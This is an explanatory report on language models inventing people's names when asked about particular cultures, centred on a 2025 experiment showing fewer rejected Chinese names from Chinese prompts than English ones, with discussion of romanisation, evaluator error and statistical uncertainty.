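# Invented names in language models' answers about particular cultures, and the effect of the prompting language

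## What counts as an invented name

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers written requests in writing. Some of its answers contain hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes as "plausible but false statements". An invented name is a hallucination in which the model, asked for singers, writers or historical figures from a particular country, lists a person who does not exist. The language of the request appears to make a difference. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), people checked Chinese names that language models had produced, and accepted 92 of 105 from prompts in Chinese and 77 of 105 from prompts in English.

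Those figures depend on what the checkers rejected, and a list of names can be wrong in several ways. If a user types "name ten Chinese singers", the possible answers fall into the following categories.

| What the model gives | Example | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| A real Chinese singer | Dou Wei, a singer and songwriter | Correct |
| A real Chinese person of another profession | Yao Ming, the basketball player | Wrong person, not an invented name |
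| A common name with many bearers, none of them a known singer | A frequent surname with a frequent given name | Invented name |
| A name with no match | A well-formed name that no search connects with anybody | Invented name |
| A famous foreigner | Adele, who is British | Wrong person, not an invented name |
| An abstention | A refusal, or a list of six | No false name |

In this report, an invented name is one that a model gives as a factual answer but that belongs to no real person or place fitting the question. If a user asks for a singer and the model gives a name that belongs only to a schoolteacher, the name counts as invented. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hundred most common surnames cover about 87 per cent of China's population, so a common surname combined with a common given name will very often belong to someone.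 A test that accepted any bearer would therefore count few names as invented.

Yao Ming and Adele don't fit the question either under a strict reading of the definition, but they belong in a separate class. Each name refers to one well-known person, and the mistake is listing that person as a Chinese singer. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction in its taxonomy of eleven hallucination types. A "fabricated entity" has no basis in the real world, while a "factual recall error" gets a fact wrong. In the paper's example of a recall error, a user asks for three pre-trained language models and the system answers BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF. TF-IDF is a real technique for weighting words in documents, but it is not a pre-trained model. Listing Yao Ming among the singers is the same sort of error. Adele more likely comes under "task requirement inconsistency", where the output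 ignores a condition in the instruction (here, the word "Chinese").

A real but wrong entry can be hard for software to catch. Xu and colleagues trained a model to detect and label hallucinations, but it often passed factual recall errors as correct. On these errors, its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was only 35.9 out of 100.

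An outsider also cannot always tell a wrong person from an invented name. If the list contains "Zhang Wei", nobody can say whether the model drew on text about the painter, the mathematician or one of several footballers of that name, or simply combined a common surname with a common given name. Zhang Wei is also the birth name of the singer Wowkie Zhang, former front man of the band The Flowers, so a checker who stops searching too early will reject a defensible answer. Wang and colleagues avoid deciding whom the model meant by counting a name as hallucinated if a Google or Wikipedia search does not connect it with a person in the profession. In a list of singers, this test would reject the basketball player Yao Ming, a name that nobody bears, and a real singer too obscure to have left a trace online. Their count of rejected names is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of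 invented ones, provided the checkers did not let invented names through.

An obscure singer is difficult to classify, since no search can prove that a person does not exist. Some definitions of hallucination avoid this problem by not requiring proof that a statement is false. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) observes that the field has not settled on one operational definition, and proposes one that covers any unhedged statement that a human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise defines "factual fabrication" as a response that looks factual but that known evidence cannot verify. Calling a name invented is a stronger claim than calling it unverified.

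A name that cannot be found may still be real. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 fictitious terms and entities, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining parts of real ones. They treated a term or entity as non-existent if it had no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, but a web search flagged 4.6 per cent of a subset as existing. They left out people's names for privacy reasons, and a local singer is probably more likely to go unrecorded than a conference or an election.

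Abstention means declining to answer, or giving fewer names than the user requested, and it needs to be counted separately. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports nearly equal accuracy for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 per cent) and the older o4-mini (24 per cent). But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent of the questions and got 26 per cent wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent and got 75 per cent wrong. Abstention is harder to score when the user asks for a list. Under Xu and colleagues' scheme, giving six singers when the user wanted ten would breach the length requirement, though six real singers serve the user better than six real and four invented ones. Wang and colleagues' prompts leave models little room to abstain, because they demand exactly ten names and forbid disclaimers. A response that abstains can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read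 64 responses in which models had declined to vouch for a fictitious concept, and found false or non-existent material about something related in eleven of them.

### How a model writes a name

A model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single Chinese character. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to turn text into probabilities, and they are set during training.

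A language model generates a singer's name in pieces, without checking it against a register of people. After "Chinese singers:" the surname "Zhang" may come first, then a given name, then a comma. If the training text mentioned a certain singer thousands of times, the model may give the rest of that singer's name a high probability once the name has begun. If the mentions were fewer, the probability is spread over many given names that could follow the surname, and whichever one the software picks, the result will look like a name.

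A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights, without searching documents. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it in much the same way. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests this kind of recall by withholding web search and asking questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which was very likely in the model's training data. A model can fail to recall a fact that its weights encode. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) profiled 13 models and found that the strongest had encoded over 95 per cent of the facts in its benchmark. Recall failures were concentrated among rare facts and questions that reverse the direction in which training text states a fact. A model that invents a singer may therefore have the names of real singers encoded in its weights.

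According to OpenAI, models master spelling because it follows consistent patterns, but they can't predict an arbitrary and seldom-mentioned fact, such as a pet's birthday, from patterns. This explains why a model can get the form of a name right even when the person is wrong. Chinese names follow a learnable pattern, with the surname first and then a given name of one or two characters, but which people with such names are singers is mostly arbitrary. A well-formed name is therefore evidence that the model has learnt how names look, but hardly any evidence that the person exists.

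Jung and Gonen created fictitious concepts without a language model, using a program that joined fragments by rule. Two fluent English speakers rated the results about as plausible as rare real terms and entities, although they found the made-up entities less specific. Some combinations matched real things by accident, and Jung and Gonen had to remove 28.3 per cent of the 109,573 combinations because they appeared in the document collection. Accidental matches must be even more common with personal names, which draw on a small stock of surnames.

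Models have some protection against making things up. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model declined to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, switched this default off, while the unknown name "Michael Batkin" did not. If a name looked familiar but the model had stored nothing else about the person, the default could switch off by mistake, leading to a plausible but untrue answer. The finding does not apply directly to a request for ten singers, because the user supplied the name in those tests and such a request contains none.

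### Prompting language and cultural cue

The prompting language is the language in which the user writes the question and instructions. A cultural cue is wording that points to a culture without changing the prompting language. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts begins 你是一位中文助手 ("You are a Chinese-language assistant") and continues in Chinese. Another begins "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant" and continues in English, so it pairs a Chinese cue with English as the prompting language. Because both prompts contain a cue, comparing them helps separate the effect of the prompting language from that of the cue. Comparing the first prompt with an English prompt that has no cue would change both at once.

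Cultural cues vary in strength. Wang and colleagues also tried a fuller persona, an inhabitant of China named Huimin Chen who was born in Beijing and likes Peking duck. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), the cue can be as slight as a shopping site the user mentions in passing, such as Fnac for France or Coupang for South Korea. The word "Chinese" in "name ten Chinese singers" is also a cultural cue. The same request written in Chinese would be a matched-language prompt, which is a prompt in the language of the culture it asks about.

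Language and culture overlap but are not the same. A question in Spanish, for example, may come from Madrid or Lima. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the two separately and calls language a noisy proxy for the wider cultural context, although its analysis treats them as closely associated.

### Romanisation

Romanisation is writing a name from another script in Latin letters. The standard system for Mandarin is pinyin, which spells the sound of each character and is usually written without tone marks. Since many characters share a syllable, a pinyin spelling often matches several names. She and colleagues give the example of "Wang Wei", which can be 王伟, 王威 or 王维, among others. To a Chinese reader these are different names, because 伟 means "great" and 威 means "power".

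She and her colleagues also measured the loss in 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals. The papers had 81,177 distinct author names in characters but 68,601 in pinyin, about 15 per cent fewer. Names in characters do not always identify one person either, since the team's method assigned the 81,177 names to 106,411 people.

In a list of singers, "Zhao Wei" may be 赵薇, an actress and singer, or 赵伟, a footballer, or 赵巍, a hammer thrower. A checker who sees only the pinyin will find the singer and accept the name. If the model had written 赵伟, the singer's existence would not support the answer. Pinyin therefore makes an invented name more likely to match a real singer by chance. It also makes a real singer harder to pick out from namesakes, and a checker who finds only footballers may reject a correct answer. Spellings also vary. The surname 张 is Zhang in pinyin, usually Chang in Taiwan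 and often Cheung in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong singer Jacky Cheung would be Zhang Xueyou in pinyin, and a search under one spelling can miss pages that use the other.

### Other senses of the terms

In work on fiction, "invented" has a different meaning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) applies the word to coined names that civil registries do not list. When the researchers banned familiar names from model-written stories, the share of German characters with a registered given name fell from 42.7 to 8.7 per cent. A character in a story need not exist, so an invented name is not a factual error. Neither is a default name, such as "Elena Vasquez", which a model produces unusually often when free to choose.

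The term "cultural hallucination" is more misleading because it sounds as if it means invented names in answers about particular cultures. Boztemir and Çalışkan use it for cultural inaccuracy in general in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cultural Hallucinations of Commercial Language Models in Turkish*. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) studies something closer to invented names, the made-up Persian idioms and proverbs that models produce or endorse. It argues that outside fact-checking cannot reliably expose them.

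*MELLA* (Gao, Fei and colleagues, 2025) uses "cultural hallucination" in yet another sense. It studies models that describe images in languages with little training data, and it applies the term to fluent descriptions that leave out what a local viewer would notice first. Its example is a photograph of Prince Abdullah bin Bandar. One model, when asked for his name, answers "unknown"; another describes a man in traditional Arab clothing with a red and white headdress. Every word of that description may be true, and "unknown" would count as an abstention in a tally of names. *MELLA* aims to correct missing names rather than invented ones, which are specific names given where no fitting person exists.

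## The experiment on Chinese names requested in English and in Chinese

The counts of 77 and 92 accepted names come from a paper that is mainly about variety in language models' answers. Wang and colleagues, at New York University and Columbia University, observed that language models give narrow answers to questions in English. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in English to recommend some singers, it named Taylor Swift, Billie Eilish and Beyoncé. The same request in Chinese produced Jay Chou, Jolin Tsai and Faye Wong. The team proposed asking a model the same question several times, varying the language or culture each time, and merging the answers.

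They also had to check that the extra names belonged to real people, because their measure of variety did not distinguish real people from invented ones. For each question they collected thirty names, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, labelled each with a nationality, an ethnicity and a region. They then calculated the entropy of the labels, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of names with label c, and divided it by its highest possible value to get a score between 0 and 1. Thirty Americans score 0 for nationality. Ten Americans, ten Chinese and ten Japanese score much higher, whether or not they exist, so a model could raise its score by inventing people of other nationalities.

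### Multilingual and multicultural prompting

Wang and colleagues compared two methods. Multicultural prompting keeps every prompt in English and changes only the cultural cue. Multilingual prompting uses the same cues but also translates each prompt into the culture's language.

Both methods begin with several versions of one question. The main experiments used an English, a Chinese and a Japanese version. The model answers each version separately. Under multilingual prompting, it answers in the language of the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini translates the Chinese and Japanese answers into English. The researchers then combine the answers into one list.

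Each method had a basic and an enhanced form. The basic cue gave only the language the assistant speaks. The enhanced cue added a name, a birthplace and a favourite food, as in the persona of Huimin Chen from Beijing. Even the basic Chinese prompt contained a cue, because the team had found in preliminary tests that changing the language alone did not make the answers more diverse.

Multilingual prompting gave slightly more varied names than multicultural prompting in all four models tested, with either cue. For GPT-4o, ordinary English prompts scored 0.315. With the basic cue, the score was 0.360 in English alone and 0.415 with the translated prompts; with the enhanced cue, it was 0.378 and 0.387. Averaged over the models, translation raised the score by about 10% with the basic cue and 4% with the enhanced one. Translating an already detailed persona would therefore add very little variety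 in names. The stronger reason to translate was that it seemed to reduce the number of false names.

The paper also checks accuracy more generally, using school mathematics problems. Multilingual prompting left GPT-4o-mini's results almost unchanged and lowered those of GPT-4o and the larger Llama model by around 5 per cent. Models can solve such problems without recalling any people, so this check has little bearing on the accuracy of names.

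### The questions and the prompts

The questions came from the People Diversity Dataset, which Preethi Lahoti and colleagues published in 2023. Its 105 questions ask for people in various professions, such as "Name some writers that inspire you", but do not ask for Chinese people. In the English conditions, only the cue suggested China; in the Chinese conditions, the language did too. A model playing a Chinese-speaking assistant could have named Toni Morrison without breaking any instruction. The experiment therefore differs slightly from a request such as "name ten Chinese singers", which specifies the nationality.

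The experiment had four conditions, combining two prompting languages with two cues. All four kept the ban on disclaimers and the requirement of exactly ten names, since comparing variety requires lists of equal length.

These rules discouraged models from abstaining in both languages, so they did not directly favour either, but they may have widened the gap in invented names. Suppose a model can recall nine real writers when prompted in Chinese and seven when prompted in English. If it must give ten names, it will invent one in Chinese and three in English. If it may stop early, it can give only the real names, and its English list would then be shorter. The experiment therefore measured the effect of language when models were pressed to fill a list, and the effect on invented names could be smaller in ordinary conversation.

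For each condition, Wang and colleagues randomly drew 105 pairs of a name and a profession from the answers to the Chinese version of the questions, using only names that GPT-4o-mini had labelled Chinese. There were also 105 questions, but the sample does not contain one name per question. Three people recruited online then searched for each name and judged whether it belonged to someone in that profession.

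### The results

| Prompting language | Cue | Valid names out of 105 | Rejected names | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Basic | 77 | 28 | 73.3% |
| Chinese | Basic | 92 | 13 | 87.6% |
| English | Enhanced | 85 | 20 | 81.0% |
| Chinese | Enhanced | 97 | 8 | 92.4% |

The validity rate, the share of names that the evaluators accepted, was higher with Chinese prompts under both cues. The difference looks larger when measured by rejected names, which the Chinese prompt reduced by just over half with the basic cue and by 60 per cent with the enhanced one. At the basic-cue rates, a user who requested ten Chinese names would get two or three that the evaluators would reject from an English prompt, and about one from a Chinese prompt.

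In both languages, the evaluators accepted more names from the persona prompts than from the basic ones. The opposite might have been expected, since asking a model to pretend to be Huimin Chen and name writers who inspire "you" could encourage it to make names up.

Samples of 105 are small enough for chance to matter, and Wang and colleagues give these rates without margins of error. The intervals below are this report's own calculations, based on the usual approximation for a difference between two proportions, with standard error √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]. For the basic cue, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 10.5 points on either side of the observed difference of 14.3. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference.

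| Comparison | Difference in validity rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese over English, basic cue | 14.3 points | 4 to 25 |
| Chinese over English, enhanced cue | 11.4 points | 2 to 20 |
| Enhanced over basic cue, in English | 7.6 points | −4 to 19 |
| Enhanced over basic cue, in Chinese | 4.8 points | −3 to 13 |

Both intervals for language lie above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the advantage of the Chinese prompts. But the intervals are wide, and the true advantage with the basic cue could be as small as 4 points or as large as 25. With the two cues pooled, the Chinese prompts produced 189 valid names out of 210 and the English prompts 162 out of 210, a difference of 12.9 points with an interval of about 6 to 20.

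Scores were higher with the enhanced cue in both languages, but neither gain is large enough to tell from chance. Pooling the languages gives a gain of 6.2 points, with an interval of roughly −1 to 13, which only just includes zero. A larger sample might well find that a persona helps.

These numbers also don't establish whether a Chinese prompt with a basic cue works better than an English prompt with a detailed persona. The evaluators accepted 92 names from the Chinese prompt and 85 from the English one, a difference of 6.7 points with an interval of about −3 to 16. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues call language "imperative" for answers that are both accurate and diverse, which is too strong given that 81 per cent of the names from English prompts with a persona were valid.

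### Repeated names

The intervals are probably too narrow as a guide to how a model would do on new questions. The formula assumes that the 105 names in a sample are independent, which is unlikely. If several questions are about musicians, Jay Chou may appear in more than one answer. The evaluators will accept him each time, but the repeats add almost no information about the model. An invented name can recur too. Models also give names in lists of ten, and a model that runs out of real people halfway down a list may invent several in a row.

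In the extreme case where every name in a sample appeared exactly twice, with the same verdict both times, each sample would hold only about 52 separate tests, and the margins would grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The interval for the basic cue would then run from about −1 to 29 points and no longer exclude zero, while the pooled interval would run from about 3 to 23. The real amount of repetition may be much lower. The four totals alone are not enough to work out the right correction, which depends on how often names recur and how errors cluster within lists.

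The team sampled the answers at random, so the ordinary intervals are adequate for estimating what share of the Chinese names in these particular answers was valid, despite the repetition. They are too narrow for predicting what the model would do with another set of professions.

### What the design leaves open

The paper tests GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but its section on hallucination does not say which produced the sampled names. An appendix describes the sample as 10 per cent of the answers, which suggests that only one model was used. One model giving ten names for each of 105 questions would produce 1,050 names, a tenth of which is 105. Four models would produce 4,200, a tenth of which is 420. If this inference is right, the experiment cannot show whether the effect holds across models. Which model it was would also matter, because Llama 3.1 8B,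 with about 8 billion parameters, has less room to store information about obscure people than Llama 3.3 70B, with about 70 billion. All four models date from 2024, so the validity rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

The selection of names adds another uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini decided which names were Chinese. It could classify invented names only by their form, but it may have used other information for some real people. Jay Chou and Jolin Tsai are Taiwanese, and if GPT-4o-mini labelled them that way, they were excluded from the pool even though an evaluator would have accepted them as singers. Excluding well-known people would lower the validity rate, possibly by different amounts in the two languages.

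Because the sample contains only Chinese names, the validity rate also does not measure how many Chinese names each prompt produced. If an English prompt returned four Chinese writers, three of them real, and a Chinese prompt returned ten, nine of them real, the validity rates would be 75 and 90 per cent, but the Chinese prompt would have supplied three times as many real Chinese writers. A model can also achieve a high validity rate by repeatedly naming the same few celebrities, which would defeat the purpose of a method meant to widen the range of people it mentions.

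When the team switched the prompt from English to Chinese, the model also answered in Chinese, and either change could have helped it recall real people. An English prompt that asked for the names in Chinese characters would separate the two effects. GPT-4o-mini also translated the Chinese answers, a step the English answers did not need. Translation can make a real name wrong by using the wrong romanisation, or turn an unfamiliar name into a familiar one.

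Wang and colleagues conclude that matching the prompting language to the culture reduces hallucination, but they checked only Chinese names. Testing American names in both languages would also have been useful. If Chinese prompts produced fewer false American names than English prompts did, the advantage would come from something about Chinese prompts in general rather than from matching. If they produced more, the case for matching would be much stronger.

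The paper does not divide the 69 rejected names into people of another profession, names with no match, and real people too obscure for a search to find. In the introduction, Wang and colleagues contrast "actual Chinese singers" with "random Chinese names", which suggests that most of the rejected names referred to nobody in particular. But if half of the 28 names rejected from the basic English prompt belonged to well-known actors listed as directors, the model would have invented at most 14 people, and part of the apparent effect of language would be a difference in errors about profession. The results establish a difference in rejected names, which probably includes a difference in invented names, but the paper does not measure invented names separately.

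The check covered only one culture and its language, Chinese, which has a great deal of text for models to learn from. The team also generated Japanese names with the same procedure but did not check them for hallucination. In a separate test of variety, they used prompts in Nepali, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian, but left out both Llama models because they did not perform well enough in those languages. A model that follows instructions poorly in Nepali may not name Nepali singers any more reliably when prompted in Nepali than in English.

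These figures and details come from the May 2025 preprint. Wang and colleagues revised the paper in September and published it in November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. The published abstract repeats the claim that matching language and cultural cues reduces hallucination, but doesn't give the counts.

### A study in which native-language prompts did not help

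An earlier experiment seems to have had the opposite result. *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model via Simulation of Synthetic Personas* (Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin, 2024) tested whether a model could imitate how people from different countries respond to political news. It found that stating a person's country improved the imitation, but writing the prompt in that person's language made it worse.

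Kwok and colleagues used as their benchmark a 2020 experiment by Linda Bos and colleagues with 7,286 participants in 14 European countries and Israel. Each participant read a version of a news story forecasting economic trouble, which blamed political elites, immigrants, both or nobody. Participants then rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7, to measure how far the story had persuaded them and how ready they were to act on it. Kwok's team gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, each participant's background and the story they had read, and the model supplied the five ratings.

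They fitted the same statistical model to the human and simulated ratings and checked whether the effects had the same direction in both, because they did not expect the language model to reproduce each person's answers. Greek participants, for example, were 1.11 points more persuaded than average on the scale, and Swedish participants were 0.78 points less persuaded. With English prompts that stated the country, GPT-3.5 got both directions right, but its differences were far too small (0.22 points up for Greece and 0.04 down for Sweden). Across all the country effects, the directions agreed 70 per cent of the time when the prompt stated the country and 51 per cent when it did not, about what guessing would achieve.

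Kwok and colleagues then kept the country in the prompt and changed the language. When each simulated person received a prompt in the main language of their country, agreement on the country effects was no longer significantly better than chance. The researchers wrote that "prompting language makes a difference, but not the correct difference". When they assigned languages to individuals at random as a control, agreement was about as good as when they used a single language for everyone. Each language apparently shifted the ratings in its own direction. If all the simulated Greeks received Greek prompts, that shift became part of the result for Greece, but random assignment spread it across all the countries.

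In response to this result, Wang and colleagues say that they aim to make answers more varied, not to reproduce the views of a particular population. They agree that the prompting language alone does little for variety, but find that it helps when combined with a cue. They also contrast their result on Chinese names with the poorer imitation that Kwok and colleagues observed, and take their own result as evidence that the native language can improve a model's performance.

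However, "performance" means different things in the two experiments. Whether somebody is a singer is a matter of fact, so a model succeeds if it retrieves the right name. In the simulation, a rating is correct only if it matches what a particular group of people answered. The model gave only numbers in that experiment, so it could not invent a person. Kwok and colleagues chose the task partly to avoid testing "mere cultural knowledge", which a list of Chinese singers requires. The same change of language could make real names easier to recall and also make the simulated ratings match the group's answers less closely.

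The studies also differ in other ways, so a direct contradiction is hard to find. Kwok and colleagues used one older model and no participants from China. Their prompts always stated the country when they varied the language, so the closest comparison in the later paper is between the two enhanced conditions, where the persona lives in China in both languages. The Chinese prompt still produced 11.4 points more valid names there. The simulation result is a good reason not to assume that native-language prompts make a model more faithful to a culture in every respect, but it gives no reason to doubt the count of names.

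### Replication

The prompting language can also shift the attitudes a model expresses. PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* describes a test in which GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, chose between pairs of circles representing the self and other people. Both models chose circles that overlapped more when the prompt was in Chinese. Like the simulated ratings, these choices have no factual answer, so the test does not replicate the result on names.

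Unreleased test materials can make such experiments hard to repeat. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025) retested similar findings about attitudes on eight newer models in English and Chinese. The original researchers had not released their test items or prompt templates, so the retest used substitutes built from the psychological scales that the original study cited. A different result could then come from the new models or from the new wording.

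The experiment on names is easier to repeat, because Wang and colleagues print their prompts in both languages and take the 105 questions from an existing dataset. But no one appears to have published a replication of the name check, in Chinese or any other language. Studies that ask the same factual question in two languages are common, but they usually ask for one known answer rather than a list. Researchers could repeat the experiment on newer models with the original prompts, record which model produced each name, and sort the rejected names by the reason for rejection. They could also add a version that allows shorter lists, which would show how many of the false names came from the demand for exactly ten.

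## How human evaluators judged the names

The counts of accepted names depend on who did the checking. Wang and colleagues recruited 84 workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All lived in the United States and were fluent in English. Three workers looked up each of the 420 sampled names on Google or Wikipedia. When they disagreed, members of the research team, which includes Chinese speakers, inspected the name.

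Each worker judged 15 or 16 names, and the median time for the whole task was about seven minutes. That leaves less than half a minute per name to read the question, search and decide. Anybody can confirm a famous name like Jay Chou in seconds. If ten of fifteen names were that famous and took ten seconds each, the worker would have about a minute for each of the other five. In that time a worker could find a singer who has a Wikipedia page, but could hardly sort through several people called Zhang Wei, some of whom appear only on pages in Chinese.

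The paper also describes the workers' task in two ways. In the main text, a name is a hallucination if the search does not associate it with the profession, but in the appendix, workers judge whether the name is a "reasonable and appropriate" answer to the question. Under the appendix's wording, a worker asked about "writers that inspire you" might accept a film director or a well-formed Chinese name that no search confirms, and might reject a real novelist with a bad reputation. The instructions were presumably the same in every condition, so the loose wording probably affected the validity rates more than the difference between conditions.

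Judgements of appropriateness also tend to vary more from person to person than judgements of fact. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, a 2025 paper on models that score other models' responses during training, reports that human annotators agreed 81 per cent of the time on whether a response was factually wrong for a culture and 72 per cent of the time on whether one was culturally appropriate. They answered the two questions about different responses, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole difference.

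### Characters or pinyin

Wang and colleagues do not say whether the workers saw names in Chinese characters or in pinyin. Since GPT-4o-mini normally translated the Chinese answers into English, the workers probably saw pinyin, or a familiar English form such as "Jay Chou".

The workers faced the same kind of search in all four conditions if every name appeared in Latin letters, but not if the names from Chinese prompts appeared in characters. Characters make it easier to tell a singer such as 赵薇 (Zhao Wei) from her namesakes, and a worker who reads no Chinese could still recognise a concert photograph or have the browser translate the page. The same singer might then pass in characters but fail in pinyin, and the difference would look like an effect of the prompting language.

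### Two kinds of mistake

A worker can accept an invented name because a real person shares it, or reject the name of a real person who is hard to find in English. For example, a Sichuan opera singer may have a long entry in a Chinese online encyclopedia but no English page.

Let p be the true validity rate, r the share of real names that workers reject, and q the share of invented names that they accept. For simplicity, "invented" here covers every name that ought to fail. Then:

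observed validity = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same relation to language models that grade answers. They also use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which recovers the true rate if the error rates are known:

p = (observed validity − q) / (1 − r − q)

If workers make both mistakes at the same rates in both languages, the observed gap between the conditions equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − r − q). As long as r + q is less than 1, equal error rates shrink a real difference but cannot create one.

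If workers never rejected a real name but accepted one invented name in five, whatever the prompting language, then the 77 names they accepted from English prompts with the basic cue would be 70 real names and 7 of the 35 invented ones. Of the 105 names from Chinese prompts with the same cue, about 89 would be real. The true validity rates would be 66.7 per cent for English and 84.5 per cent for Chinese, a gap of about 18 points instead of 14.

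Unequal error rates are a more serious problem because they could account for the whole gap between the two languages. Suppose the Chinese and English prompts each produced 92 real names out of 105. If workers recognised all 92 from the Chinese prompts but rejected 15 of the 92 from the English prompts, or about 16 per cent, they would have accepted 92 and 77 names, which are the published counts.

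| Assumed mistakes (basic cue) | True validity, English prompt | True validity, Chinese prompt | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 87.6% | 14.3 points |
| Workers accept 20% of invented names in both languages | 66.7% | 84.5% | 17.9 points |
| Workers reject 10% of real names in both languages | 81.5% | 97.4% | 15.9 points |
| Workers reject 10% of real names in Chinese only | 73.3% | 97.4% | 24.0 points |
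| Workers reject 16.3% of real names in English only | 87.6% | 87.6% | 0 |
| Workers accept 53.6% of invented names in Chinese only | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0 |

The last row looks unlikely, because workers would have to accept more than half of the invented names from one language and none from the other. The row above it requires a smaller imbalance. With the persona cue, a rejection rate of about 12 per cent in English alone would be enough.

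If workers saw only Latin letters, they seem more likely to have rejected real people named in answer to Chinese prompts than to English ones. A model prompted in English presumably favours people who appear in English text, whom an American can find more easily, while a Chinese prompt may bring up people who are famous mainly in China. In that case, the true gap would be larger than the published one. Acceptance rates were high, however, which limits how many real names workers can have rejected. Unless they accepted invented names more readily than real ones, they rejected at most about 12 per cent of the real names in the basic Chinese sample, and about 8 per cent in the one with a persona.

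The team's inspection of disagreements gives some further protection. If the inspectors corrected every name on which the workers split, only unanimous mistakes remained. If three workers erred independently, each would have to reject about 55 per cent of real names for all three to reject the same real name 16 per cent of the time. Their mistakes were surely not independent, though, since all three could search for the same spelling and get the same unhelpful page. Mistakes could therefore explain the whole gap only if the workers shared a source of error that affected one condition much more than the other. A difference in script could be such a source, so the missing detail about characters and pinyin is important.

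Uneven errors of this kind have reversed a comparison in another setting. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both 95 per cent intervals excluded zero. Both graders were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. Using more questions would have narrowed the intervals but not corrected the result.

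### Agreement between evaluators

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the three workers agreed. That figure would show whether the task was clear and how many verdicts depended on the team's own inspection.

Other studies usually report Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects the agreement between two raters for the amount expected by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

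Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference when nearly all the answers deserve the same label. In *FFE-Hallu*, a study of made-up Persian idioms, two native speakers labelled each model's outputs as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed on 94 per cent of Qwen3-235B's outputs and 91.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's, but κ was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 86 per cent agreement on Qwen's outputs and 47 per cent on GPT-4.1's. *FFE-Hallu* attributes the high raw agreement on Qwen to fabrications that are easy to spot, and adds that stronger models produce more borderline cases. Raw agreement is weak support for this explanation, because κ was lower for Qwen than for GPT-4.1.

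The same caution applies to *MEDAL* (2025), which covers open-ended conversation. Two annotators per language agreed on whether a reply was non-factual 94 per cent of the time in English and 96 per cent in Chinese. If non-factual replies were rare, agreement could be this high even if the annotators seldom marked the same replies as non-factual.

Raters agree strongly when they have something definite to compare an answer with. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers per language received 45 minutes of training, then compared an original sentence with an edited version that might contain a planted error. Their κ was 0.75 in English, 0.72 in Arabic and 0.81 in Turkish. A follow-up, *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), used the same approach and found substantial to near-perfect agreement in every language. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators had verified answers and supporting evidence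 to consult, and κ was between 0.94 and 0.98 for all 17 models tested.

The Prolific workers had no such reference and had to find the evidence themselves. No reference list could have confirmed that a person was not a singer. Even a high κ would not have shown that their judgments were correct, because three Americans who all failed to find a real Sichuan opera singer would wrongly agree that the name was invented.

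### Native speakers and outsiders

A Chinese reader could search in Chinese characters, read the results and tell a pop singer from a music teacher. The recent studies do not directly show how much that would change the verdicts, because those that examine raters closely tend to use only native speakers. The work of 2025 and 2026 appears to include no comparison in which native and outside raters check the same answers for factual errors.

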